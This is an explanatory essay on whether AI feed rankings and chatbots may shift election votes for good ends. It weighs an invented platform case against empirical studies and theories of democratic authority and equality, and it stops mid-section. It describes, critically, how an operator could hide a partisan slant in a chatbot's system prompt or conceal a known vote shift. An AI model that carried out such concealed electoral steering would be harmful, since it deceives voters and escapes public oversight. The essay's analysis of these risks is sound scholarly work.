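# Can good outcomes justify AI influence over democratic elections?

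## The question and the terms it needs

Voters now read much of their political content through artificial intelligence. Social media companies use it to choose which posts each person sees and in what order. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions about parties and policies, and other tools rewrite or summarise what citizens say to one another. Any of these can change how people vote, sometimes while doing something most people would welcome, such as making supporters of rival parties less hostile to each other. Regulators, auditors and company policy teams have to decide whether that benefit justifies the effect on votes.

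In an invented case, a country has two large parties, A and B, and a social media platform changes how it orders posts to reduce hostility between their supporters. Posts that insult or threaten the other side move down the feed, and posts that people on both sides tend to like move up. The rule mentions neither party. Some months later, surveys show that hostility has fallen, but also that some users who supported A now intend to vote for B, with no matching movement the other way. The company defends the change by pointing to the fall in hostility, which is an aggregate outcome, meaning a result averaged over a whole society. Party A points to its lost votes and asks who gave the company permission. What would have to be true for the change to be acceptable?

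The fall in hostility is realistic. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one, narrowed a little. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. This matters to Party A because such supporters are presumably easier for a rival to win. But the paper's main text doesn't list vote choice among its outcomes, so the switch from A to B remains an assumption.

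It is a reasonable one, because a rule that ignores party labels can still affect one party more. *F*** You Biden* (Singh, Mondal and Menczer, 2026) examined 2.4 million replies to political posts on X from the same election. Republican posts were only negligibly more hostile than Democratic ones, and replies across party lines were more hostile than replies within a party in both directions. But Republican-leaning accounts sent about 757,000 replies to Democratic posts, while Democratic-leaning accounts sent about 206,000 to Republican posts. A platform that demoted hostile replies to the other side would therefore probably demote far more Republican replies than Democratic ones, even if its code never named a party. The party affected more could also change with the news, because *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media* (2026) found that the gap between left and right in hostile language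 varies by issue.

### How the systems work

A recommender is the algorithm that chooses and orders what a user sees in a feed. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich describe the usual design in *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Scoring every post for every user would take too much computing, so a first step that needs little computing picks a shortlist. A model then scores each shortlisted post for its likely relevance to that user, often by predicting clicks, likes or comments, and the feed shows the highest-scoring posts first. The result also depends on moderation models that lower the score of abusive posts, suggestions of accounts to follow, and hand-written rules such as a limit on consecutive posts from one person. The platform in the invented case has added a measure of hostility to the scoring.

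A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Further training, much of it on people's ratings of its answers, turns it into a chatbot. Chance plays a part in each reply. Fisher, Appel and colleagues point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that a model could therefore be even-handed on average and still lean in a particular answer.

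The operator (the company or person who decides how an AI system behaves in use) can steer a chatbot with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user normally does not see. It can be very short. To sort posts by party, Singh and colleagues gave their model the system prompt "You are a political text analyst." Fisher and colleagues cite Anthropic's use of system prompts to steer its models away from subjective political questions. Because one added sentence can affect every conversation with the product, the system prompt is an easy place to put a partisan slant, and an auditor should ask to read it early.

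### Four kinds of influence

Open advocacy is an attempt to win votes by someone who admits to it. For example, Party B might pay for a chatbot that carries the party's name and argues for its tax plan. This can work. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues report in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that messages written by GPT-3, an early language model, raised Americans' support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2 to 4%. But readers know who is behind the message and can discount it as they would a party leaflet.

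A system has a disclosed slant when it favours one side and its operator says so. A news app might tell readers that it writes its summaries from a conservative point of view, and leave them free to choose another. Fisher and colleagues list such labelling as one way to approximate neutrality, but concede that it does not remove the harm biased content can do.

A hidden slant is one that the operator knows about and conceals. For example, an operator might promise balanced information on an election assistant's home page while instructing the assistant, in its system prompt, to mention Party B's successes first. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) imagines concealment on a larger scale, in a 2029 campaign whose posts look like heartfelt messages from neighbours but come from an AI model with opaque backers. Party B's labelled chatbot could use exactly the same words, but the voters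 in Altman's scenario lack the information that would let them discount those words.

The remaining kind of influence is an unintended side effect of another aim. X's Community Notes programme flags a post as misleading when a diverse range of users agree that it is. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that the programme flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. They attribute the gap to a difference in what the two groups share rather than to political bias. An uneven result therefore does not by itself prove that a rule is unfair.

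The slant in the invented case begins as a side effect, but it may not stay one. Suppose an analyst at the company notices the movement from A to B and tells the managers, who keep the rule and say nothing. The code has not changed, but the operator now knows about the slant and hides it. Outsiders will struggle to tell when this happens because they cannot fully read a decision-maker's intent, so internal records matter as much as any test of the feed. Users will be of little help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that raised or lowered hostile political posts in people's X feeds for a week. Across all groups, 74% of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience.

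### Compared with what?

If the platform moved votes, people would have voted differently under some alternative. That alternative is the baseline, and somebody has to specify it. Every feed puts some post first, so a feed with no influence is not an option. *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024), a lecture on how platforms allocate attention, goes furthest, counting every post on a platform as amplified compared with the reach it would have from a private server.

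Chatbots have the same difficulty, since every answer selects some facts and omits others. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how much of the budget should go to schools. A model that replies only with the current share may seem to endorse it. Refusing to answer doesn't avoid the problem, they argue, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) defines one workable baseline as the answer that gets as much approval as possible from people with opposing views, and about equal approval from each group.

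The usual baseline for feeds is reverse-chronological order, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts with such a feed. Against that baseline, Twitter's ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

The chronological feed is not neutral. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes* reports that when researchers moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election, people saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Chronological and algorithmic feeds may also draw on different posts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's "For You"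 feed with its chronological "Following" feed and notes that "For You" adds posts from accounts the user does not follow. Differences between these feeds therefore reflect which posts are chosen as well as their order.

A chronological feed is also affected by the platform's past ranking, which influenced whom users follow. Lum and Lazovich show this by simulating 100 accounts that are alike except that the ranking gives some of them an undeserved boost. In each round, users see a selection of posts and follow a few of the accounts behind them. After 50 rounds, the simulation compares the ranked feed with a chronological one. If the boost has been constant throughout, the comparison shows no amplification, because users already follow the favoured accounts in disproportionate numbers. If the earlier ranking had been fair, a large boost would have shown up as about four times the exposure.

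Something similar seems to happen on real platforms. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users in 2023 to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Turning the algorithm on moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, but turning it off had no comparable effect. This appears to be partly because users kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had introduced to them. An auditor who only switched the algorithm off would have wrongly concluded that it had no political effect.

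The invented platform has at least two plausible baselines. Comparing the new feed with the one it replaced shows the effect of the company's decision, but not whether the old feed was fair. If the old feed had favoured A for years, part of B's gain may be a correction. Comparing the new feed with a chronological one shows the effect of the company's ranking as a whole, subject to the problems above. Whoever judges the case should name the baseline before seeing the results, because afterwards each party will prefer the one that suits it.

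### Reading the numbers

In a randomized experiment, chance decides who receives a treatment. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 participants, leaving 2,729 with the platforms' normal ranking and giving each of the others one of five altered versions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is the likely cause. A simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Hostility in the invented country, for example, might have fallen because the campaign ended.

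Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. Among users who began on the chronological feed, Gauthier and colleagues found that 8.0% of those who stayed there followed a conservative account, against 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. That is an increase of 3.7 percentage points, or a relative increase of 46%. Both figures are correct, but a company and its critics would probably quote different ones.

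A standard deviation (SD) measures how much people typically differ from the average, and it lets researchers compare effects across surveys that use different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD moves someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Gauthier and colleagues measured an overall shift in political views of 0.12 SD. Stray and colleagues lowered their index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD, including a 1.5-point narrowing on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the parties. These effects are small, but whether they matter in an election depends on how close it is, and converting a shift in opinion into votes and seats takes a separate calculation.

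A study can also fail to detect a difference that exists. Piccardi and colleagues found that moving hostile posts down made people about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, with a plausible range from almost zero to 4 degrees. They detected no difference between supporters of the two parties, but with an average effect that uncertain, they could easily have missed a modest one.

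### Elections as a contest for votes

Advertising, debates and scandals change votes all the time, so Party A needs to explain what is special about a feed. The economist Joseph Schumpeter offers a useful starting point in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (2006; first published in 1942). He rejected the view that the people hold a definite opinion on every issue and elect representatives to carry it out. In his account, voters choose who will make decisions, and would-be leaders gain that power through a "competitive struggle for the people's vote". Voters can also remove a government, and refusing to re-elect it is normally their only control over it. Democratic competition, in this sense, is the contest in which parties and candidates seek votes and can lose office.

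Schumpeter compared electoral competition with competition in business, which is never perfect. His definition of democracy includes unfair and even fraudulent campaigning, because excluding it would leave an ideal that no country meets. He also expected leaders to manufacture some of the popular will they claim to serve. By his test, the invented country is still a democracy after the platform changes its feed. Party A therefore cannot win its argument with his definition alone. It also needs a theory of what makes a contest fair or its result legitimate.

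However, the definition helps show what is odd about the company's position. A and B both seek votes, and voters can vote out whichever governs badly. The company changes the conditions under which the two parties compete, but voters cannot remove it at the next election.

Judging a case of this kind involves five tasks, and the order matters:

1. Choose the standards. Someone who already knows which party gained will be tempted to pick a standard to fit.
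2. Test the system. Find out whether the feed or chatbot treats A and B differently, measured against a named baseline.
3. Estimate the effect on people. A slanted output may persuade nobody, and a rule that looks even-handed may still move votes.
4. Check the claimed benefit. Hostility must have fallen because of the change, and any costs belong in the account too: the participants in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.
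5. Decide on a response, which could be to leave the system alone, require disclosure, change the rule or forbid it.

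## The case for judging the influence by its results

The company behind the invented feed has an obvious reply to Party A: the country is better off. Supporters of the two parties dislike each other less, and a few votes changing hands is a small price. Set out in full, the strongest version of this defence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Elections and other democratic procedures are tools, and only the results of using a tool can justify it.
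2. The new ranking produces better results than any feasible alternative, with all its effects counted.
3. No more respectful means, such as announcing the change or letting users choose it, would do as well.
4. The company may therefore keep the new ranking, even though it moves votes from A to B.

The argument depends most on premise 2. Philosophers mostly dispute premise 1, but accepting it settles only how to judge the feed. Judging it requires comparing the new feed with everything else the company could have done, over a period long enough to include the effects on who governs. A survey showing less hostility is not enough to make that comparison, even if hostility did fall.

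### Democracy as a tool

Premise 1 states instrumentalism, the view that only the results of democratic procedures can justify them. Proceduralists disagree because they think fair procedures give decisions authority partly or wholly apart from the results.

The philosopher Richard Arneson is one of the main defenders of instrumentalism. Arneson (2004) argues in *Democracy is not intrinsically just* that people have a right to political power only to the extent that granting it has the best consequences overall. In his view, being born in a modern country doesn't entitle anyone to an equal say, just as noble birth doesn't entitle an aristocrat to rule.

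In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, Arneson (2019) gives the example of five strangers roped together high on a mountain. Three are experienced climbers who have led people to safety before, and two are novices. The novices want an equal vote on the route, since everyone's life depends on it. Arneson sides with the experienced climbers. He thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision when doing so makes it worse and others suffer from the mistake. He adds that restricting the novices isn't paternalism, because it protects other people.

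Voters are in a similar position, since everyone has to live under the government they choose. If hostility leads people to vote badly, a platform that reduces it benefits the whole country. But the platform's managers have no record of improving elections, whereas the climbers on Arneson's rope have a record of success. The novices on the rope also know who is giving the orders, while few users of any feed know who set its rules.

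Arneson favours democracy on instrumental grounds and denies that expertise gives anyone a right to power. Rule by experts might produce better laws and still leave people with worse lives, for instance because voting encourages public spirit and a willingness to cooperate. He also leaves open which results count. An instrumentalist might care about total welfare, how resources are distributed, or whether citizens relate to one another as equals. The company has picked lower hostility as its measure and would have to defend that choice too.

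Jason Brennan goes further in *What Is Democracy Worth?* (Foundation for Economic Education, 2016), a summary of his book *Against Democracy*. He calls democracy "nothing more than a hammer" and says we should replace it if we find a better one. He argues against the purest form of proceduralism by pointing out that a majority could follow an ideal procedure and still vote to permit an atrocity. This shows that results matter, but not that only results matter, so a proceduralist who gives some weight to both procedure and results can accept the example.

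Brennan's own principle of competence is a problem for the company. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011) describes a doctor who consults a witchdoctor about a patient with bronchitis. The witchdoctor tosses alphabet soup into a fire, and the letters happen to spell the name of a drug. Brennan argues that the doctor has done wrong even if the drug is the right one. He applies the same reasoning to juries and electorates, arguing that people lack authority to impose a serious decision on others if they reached it in an unacceptable way, even if the decision was correct. He would also reject the defence that the decisions are good on average, because a defendant convicted by a careless jury gains nothing from that jury's careful work in other trials. So if a hidden slant led voters to choose the better party without good reason, Brennan's principle would seem to count against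 the result.

Brennan would limit voting to citizens who can show that they are competent. He concedes that this might be unjust, but thinks it would be less unjust than universal suffrage. David Estlund objects to rule by experts because others may reasonably refuse to accept the experts' authority. Brennan's proposal is a change in electoral law, which citizens would know about and could campaign against.

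A critical review of Brennan's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* answers him largely by pointing to democracy's results. It argues that democracies avoid famines, don't go to war with one another, and do much better than other systems on basic human rights, while the Soviet Union, whose leaders claimed to know people's true interests, was mostly a disaster. According to the reviewer, poorly informed voters manage by relying on shortcuts, such as the opinions of better-informed friends, and on people who warn them when a shortcut stops working. A concealed slant in a chatbot would damage this arrangement, because the people who might give the warning wouldn't know that anything was wrong.

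Artificial intelligence makes premise 1 less comfortable to accept. In *The Perfect Politician*, Theodore Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", a system that has read everything ever digitised and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. He argues that if engineers could overcome its biases and protect it from hackers, a consistent instrumentalist would have to consider it a moral obligation to hand political decisions over to it. Lechterman presents this as a reason to look for stronger foundations for democracy. The algocrat is also far from the invented case, because it is assumed to be reliable, while the evidence for the platform is a measure of hostility and some survey results.

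### Improving beliefs without asking

The company might say that its users hold false beliefs about their opponents, and that calmer feeds correct those beliefs. This would be epistemic paternalism. On the standard definition used in *A Puzzle of Epistemic Paternalism* (Aird, 2022), that means interfering with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, without consulting them, and at least partly to make them better informed.

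The classic example, from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, is a judge who keeps misleading evidence from a jury. Facebook did something comparable in 2019, when it began demoting websites that got a suspiciously large share of their traffic from Facebook. Defenders of such rules point out that most people want accurate beliefs and so would probably endorse the help if they thought about it.

The invented feed meets the first two conditions but perhaps not the third. The company set out to reduce hostility, and people can become friendlier without becoming better informed. A feed that shows fewer insults might also hide a harsh but accurate accusation against a candidate. To rely on epistemic paternalism, the company needs evidence that users now know more, for example that supporters of each party describe the other's policies more accurately.

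Aird accepts that epistemic paternalism is sometimes justified and that it can work. He cites a finding that sharing of fake news articles on Facebook fell by 75% after the company stopped fake news sites from advertising. But he worries about who would do it, because only governments and very large companies can control information on the necessary scale, and he thinks they are badly placed to act reliably in people's interests. Goldman gave a similar warning about the state and other "powerful organ[s] of society". The judge, by contrast, follows public rules of evidence, and lawyers for both sides can object and appeal.

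### The costs of leaving things alone

The company also argues that votes were never free of this kind of influence. Media owners decide which stories to run. Donors pay for advertising. Feeds designed to hold attention reward whatever gets a reaction, and Gauthier and colleagues found in an experiment that X's ordinary algorithm moved political views in a conservative direction. Lechterman notes that powerful groups often influence which people or issues reach a vote, and that private campaign finance makes electoral democracy less equal. If the platform returned to its old ranking, it would still affect the election and would also bring back the hostility.

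This is a good argument against assuming that restraint is harmless. Anyone who judges by results should count the harms the company could have prevented as well as those it causes. Suppose the old feed had amplified false rumours about B because angry users shared them. B's supporters could fairly complain if the company knew this and did nothing.

But a bad status quo doesn't show that a particular change would improve on it. Arneson makes this point about democracy as a whole. He says a flaw in democracy doesn't prove that an alternative would be better, just as a market failure doesn't prove that regulation would help. The company has to compare its ranking with other ways of dealing with the same problem. It could remove the false rumours, for example, or let users choose between several feeds. Lawmakers could limit donations or require broadcasters to give both parties airtime.

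Others can use this argument too. A newspaper owner who supports A could point to the platform's influence as a reason to slant the news the other way, and the platform could then point to the newspaper. Both would be describing the status quo correctly. An instrumentalist should take into account the likely result, which is more slanted information from more sources, with no particular reason to expect the slants to cancel out.

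### When many voters follow one source

The defence so far assumes that an outside influence can improve on what voters would decide for themselves. The jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, gives a reason to doubt this. It concerns a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right more than half the time, and one voter's mistakes don't make another's more likely, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and the chance that it is right approaches 100% as the group grows.

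If 101 voters each have an independent 55% chance of being right, about 55.6 of them will be right on average, with a typical variation of about 5. The number falls below the 51 needed for a correct majority only about one time in six, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, because individual mistakes, though common, mostly cancel out.

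Now suppose that all 101 voters ask the same chatbot and follow its recommendation. Their votes all reflect one judgement, so the majority is right exactly as often as the chatbot. The table also shows what happens if only 20 voters follow the chatbot and the other 81 still judge for themselves.

| How often the chatbot is right | Majority right if all 101 follow it | Majority right if 20 follow it |
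|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 70% | 70% | 73% |
| 55% | 55% | 59% |

The chatbot that is right 95% of the time supports the case for judging influence by its results, because the group is right only 84% of the time without it. The chatbot that is right 70% of the time is more accurate than any single voter, so each voter does well to follow it, but the group becomes less reliable when they all do. A company could therefore truthfully report that its assistant had made every user better informed, even though it had made the electorate worse at choosing.

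The 20 followers have almost as much effect as all 101 would because they all vote the same way. When the chatbot is wrong, 51 of the other 81 voters must be right to outvote the followers, which happens only about 9% of the time. In a very large electorate of this kind, voters can overcome a mistaken chatbot only if fewer than one in eleven follow it.

AI can also help without replacing anyone's judgement. If a tool explained the arguments and raised each voter's accuracy from 55% to 60%, while their mistakes remained independent, the majority of 101 voters would be right about 98% of the time. That is more accurate than obeying a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, and more respectful. It therefore bears directly on premise 3. But keeping the mistakes independent is difficult. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that voters' independence and their competence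 are in fundamental tension. One likely reason is that the sources that inform people also give them the same errors, and a tool used by millions would do this on a large scale.

Real voters aren't independent. They read the same newspapers and listen to the same friends, so 84% overstates the accuracy of the electorate that an AI system would be influencing. But the theorem can still hold under some kinds of deference. In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Estlund shows that the presence of opinion leaders does not easily settle whether voters are independent. An auditor would need to find out whether an assistant's users make the same mistakes, which is more useful to know than how many users it has.

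The theorem also requires that the question have a correct answer. In a handbook chapter on jury theorems, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. The assumption suits a factual question, such as which party's tax plan would cost more, much better than a choice between A and B, because people who agree on all the facts may still want different things from a government. The company can use the theorem to defend a tool that corrects factual errors, but it would need a further argument to show that B was the right answer.

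### Hidden influence or better public rules

Premise 3 makes it difficult for the defence to justify keeping the influence secret. The company could usually do in public whatever it does in secret, so public influence is one of the alternatives that secret influence must have better results than.

The new ranking would probably work about as well if it were public, because users who know that insults move down the feed still see fewer of them. Some users might object or leave, and writers of hostile posts might learn to disguise them. To justify secrecy, those drawbacks would have to outweigh the benefit of letting users and both parties check the company's work. If they don't, premise 3 is false for the hidden version and the company should announce the change.

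Some influence does depend on secrecy. The assistant instructed in its system prompt to mention B's successes first would lose much of its effect if voters read the prompt, because they would discount what it told them. To defend it, the operator would have to argue that voters do better without information they would consider relevant. Instrumentalism alone doesn't rule out such a defence. If deceiving voters once were the only way to prevent a catastrophe, an instrumentalist who recognised no other limits would have to permit it. But Arneson says that his view about choosing political arrangements is compatible with moral limits on the means used to bring them about, so premise 1 doesn't commit its supporters to accepting every means.

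Hidden influence also does badly on results in ordinary elections. Nobody outside the company can correct its mistakes, and if the influence is exposed, voters may stop trusting accurate information from the same source. The instrumentalist writings above mostly concern institutions that people could know about. Brennan wants a voting law, and Arneson's climbers take charge openly. In another of Arneson's examples, trained lifeguards organising a beach rescue have to assert their authority before anyone has a duty to obey. These arguments support changing the public rules more than they support evading them.

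### One act or a general permission

Suppose the company is right that its ranking reduced hostility, that the country is better governed under B, and that no open method would have worked. This would justify a single act, but a regulator has to decide on a rule, such as "operators may shift votes when they judge that the results will be good". Many people would then act on that rule, including some with poor judgement or a financial interest in the winner.

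A rule that lets operators shift votes whenever they believe it would improve an election can do harm even if most of the acts under it do good. Suppose ten operators act on that belief and seven of them are right. Each success brings one unit of benefit. Each mistake does three units of harm, because a bad government that owes its victory to a feed has a reason to protect the feed's owner, and voters then find that government harder to remove. The total is seven units of benefit and nine of harm. With these invented values, the rule does good only if operators are right more than three times in four.

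Many instrumentalists would reject the rule for this kind of reason. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, Arneson bases democracy's legitimacy on how it operates over time compared with any feasible alternative. He is judging a lasting system, which can be the best available even if someone could have improved on one of its elections. His claim about political power also concerns the consequences of granting it. Applying that test to the platform means asking what happens when operators in general have the power to move votes, and how parties would behave once they knew. Parties would probably court platform owners or try to buy a platform.

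The company could object that the prohibition sacrifices a real benefit for the sake of a rule. If the company is one of the seven, stopping it makes the country worse off. An instrumentalist can admit that and still support the prohibition, because the three mistaken operators are just as confident and nobody can reliably identify them in advance. Licensing only the competent operators wouldn't solve the problem. Arneson sees the same obstacle to giving extra votes to the wise. A test can measure knowledge and skill at reasoning, but people can use both for bad ends, and nobody knows how to design a neutral test of good judgement about justice.

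A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit. It could let operators demote insults and threats from every side if they publish the policy, let outsiders measure its effect on each party, and report any shift in votes they find. Under such a rule, the invented company could have kept its new ranking, at least while evidence was still being gathered, but it would have had to tell both parties about the shift from A to B as soon as its analyst noticed it.

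## Whether the influence respects equal power and fair competition

Suppose the invented platform's new ranking won B the election, and the country is better off for it. Party A can still object that the company had no authority to do this, that it now stands above ordinary citizens, that nobody can check it, or that it has damaged the contest for votes. None of these objections depends on bad results. They overlap but concern different wrongs, and a regulator who treats them as one could easily write a rule that also forbids newspaper endorsements.

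### Being right and being in charge

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. He calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to treat patients comes mainly from their consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so political power needs some other basis.

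Estlund finds it in what people could accept. A justification for power over others must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He doesn't give a full list of what disqualifies a view, but a belief that one's own race should rule the others would do it. Being mistaken would not. Even if the pope has a direct line to God's will, Estlund says, it doesn't follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Applied to the platform, the argument runs:

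1. Nobody has authority over others without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept.
2. Many supporters of A hold qualified views and reject the claim that the company knows who should govern.
3. The company therefore has no authority to settle the election, even if B was the better choice.

Results still count for something in this theory. If fairness were all that mattered, Estlund argues, a country could replace its elections with a coin toss. Citizens would be equally unable to change the outcome, and nobody would have to pay for a campaign. Hardly anyone would accept this, presumably because people expect voters to decide at least slightly better than chance. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must hold a convicted prisoner even if the jury made a mistake, but would have no such duty if juries reached their verdicts at random. Similarly, a law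 can bind people who rightly think it unjust, because it came from a procedure with some tendency to get things right. Estlund's view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, requires democracy to beat chance and to be the most accurate of the procedures that all qualified points of view could accept, even if other procedures would be more accurate.

The jury comparison can be turned against the company. If a court clerk who is sure that the defendant is guilty quietly removes some confusing exhibits, the jury may convict the right person, but people who doubt the verdict have much less reason to accept it, because that reason came from how the jury was supposed to reach it. For elections, Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, attributes the tendency to get things right to ordinary discussion and reasoning between people. An operator who secretly decides which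 arguments voters hear is tampering with that discussion, though one who moves threats down the feed under a published rule may be improving it.

An instrumentalist can answer that the company never claimed authority. Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions, and the company requires nothing of anyone, since its users vote as they please. Estlund also does not think that justice demands equal influence, since some unequal distributions may produce more just decisions.

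*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) answers part of this reply with a thought experiment. In "Pre-Emptopolis", people spend most of their time in a virtual world whose designers have removed every option they disapprove of. Nobody can steal there, and software blocks any message that breaks the designers' rules. The designers issue no commands, because nobody could disobey them, yet it still makes sense to ask what gives them the right to choose the rules. Lazar concludes that authority concerns the right to govern, which includes settling a community's norms and putting them into practice. Unlike a company that buys an advertisement, a company that decides which political messages reach an audience is governing in this sense.

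The instrumentalist can also reject premise 1 and ask why mistaken objections should prevent better government. People who suffer under a bad government gain little from the fact that everyone could accept the procedure that produced it. Estlund replies that there is a true answer to what counts as a justification, and that this answer may give weight to views that are wrong about other things. Neither side is likely to persuade the other. But the test is useful in practice even to someone who doubts it, because it separates aims that supporters of both parties could accept, such as "fewer threats in the feed", from aims they could not, such as "B should win".

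### Standing above other citizens

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that many political ideas, including democracy and the objection to corruption, rest on people's claim not to be placed beneath others in a social hierarchy, a view sometimes called relational equality. Large differences in power create such a hierarchy unless something tempers them. Democracy helps because citizens who have an equal opportunity to influence decisions are not one another's subjects. An operator who can secretly move a great many votes has far more influence than other citizens, with nothing to temper it, and so becomes their superior even if it treats them kindly.

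According to Valliere, in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, Kolodny considers whether someone can be inferior to a person whose power is so obscure that nobody, including the person who holds it, knows about it. He calls this an "exotic possibility" but doesn't think that ignorance alone settles whether the relationship is a hierarchy. The invented platform was in roughly this position until its analyst noticed the movement from A to B. After that, the managers knew about the platform's power but the voters didn't, which is a more ordinary kind of hierarchy.

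*What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) objects that the argument also makes representative government hard to defend on grounds of equality, because elected officials have wide discretion between elections. A supporter of Kolodny can answer that voters can remove officials but not the platform's managers. *Democracy and Social Equality* makes the deeper criticism that unequal political power is at best contingently related to social inequality. For example, the engineer who adjusts the ranking has power over the election but may be badly paid and receive no deference in daily life.

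The best instrumentalist reply is to count standing among the results, which Arneson's theory allows because it doesn't fix which results matter. The comparison might then favour the company. Lazar distinguishes the power that operators have over users from the power that systems give some users over others, for example to harass them. A feed that demotes threats adds to the operator's power but reduces the harasser's, so concern for equality counts both for and against it. Kolodny's supporters can insist that each citizen holds the claim personally, and that a benefit to someone else doesn't cancel it. More data about the feed wouldn't resolve this central disagreement.

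Whether AI influence respects equal power also depends on whether citizens should have equal influence or equal opportunity for influence. Wodak, in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, reports that equal opportunity is the orthodox view, but leans towards equal influence. If Party B pays for an openly partisan chatbot and Party A could afford one too, the parties have equal opportunity, even if B's chatbot turns out to be much more persuasive. Someone who wants equal influence would still see a problem. The concealed slant in the platform's ranking violates equality on either view, because no other citizen has a chance to use the ranking to influence voters.

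In *Replies*, Kolodny suggests two possible remedies for unequal power over a shared framework of social life. People could be given equal influence over it, or it could be changed so that it gives nobody greater power. For a feed, the first might mean giving users and parties a say in the ranking rules, and the second might mean letting users choose between rankings by different providers so that no single rule reaches everyone.

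### Power that depends on goodwill

The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of the republican view of freedom, which is unrelated to the American party. On this view, a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with their choices, even if the power is never used. The standard example is a slave who may go years without a beating, but only because the master feels like being kind.

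The objection to the platform also assumes that changing the feed can interfere with political choices and that nobody outside the company can stop it. Lazar's account of algorithmic power supports the second assumption. Laws and languages affect whole populations, but no single person can change them quickly. A matchmaker can act deliberately and adapt to each client, but can only take on so many. Lazar argues that algorithmic systems combine the reach of laws and languages with the flexibility of a matchmaker, so that "a single individual's whim" can change how billions of people deal with one another. His example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of politically polarising messages. The invented company made a similar change, which a later decision could reverse just as easily.

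Lazar doesn't accept Pettit's conception of freedom. He thinks that eliminating every possibility of domination is neither achievable nor desirable, and that the republican ideal combines several complaints that are clearer when separated. He prefers to ask how great the risk of wrongful interference is, and to treat equality and collective self-determination as separate values. The difference affects how much credit a company should get for good behaviour. On the republican view, a platform with no outside check dominates its users even if its record has been spotless for twenty years. On Lazar's view, that record can lower the risk to users' liberty, but it doesn't give them a say.

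Lazar thinks anyone who governs must explain what their power is for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to it. Pointing to less hostility explains only what the power is for. Good procedure wouldn't be enough either. Lazar gives the example of the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content. He finds its decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but thinks it lacks authority to govern because the company created it unilaterally. In his view, that authority has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

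An instrumentalist will say that unchecked power is bad because people tend to abuse it, and that a full account of the results already includes this risk. If the risk were negligible, the instrumentalist would see nothing left to object to. Republicans object to the unchecked power itself, but giving the state control over it might only move the problem, since a ministry that could overrule a company's feed might hold unchecked power too. *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) holds that giving national governments the same access to people's digital lives would be even less attractive than leaving the power with technology companies. Republicans therefore need a check that is itself subject to checks, such as published rules that courts, rival parties and independent auditors can all use.

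Lazar accepts that unaccountable power may be justified in a grave emergency if nothing else would work. Outside emergencies, he says, people should try to resolve the objections to power before overriding them, and if they can do so without giving up too much, overriding them is unnecessary. The new ranking would probably have worked even if the company had disclosed it, so the company can't defend the secrecy as necessary.

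### Insiders who set the terms

In a 1998 article, *Politics as Markets*, the American law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes examined "partisan lockups", in which those who hold power use election rules to shut out competition. Pildes later described their approach as structural, with competitiveness as a key value that should guide election law. The clearest case is gerrymandering, where a party draws electoral districts to its own advantage. Residents of these districts can still vote, and each vote is counted once, so the damage is visible only in the map as a whole.

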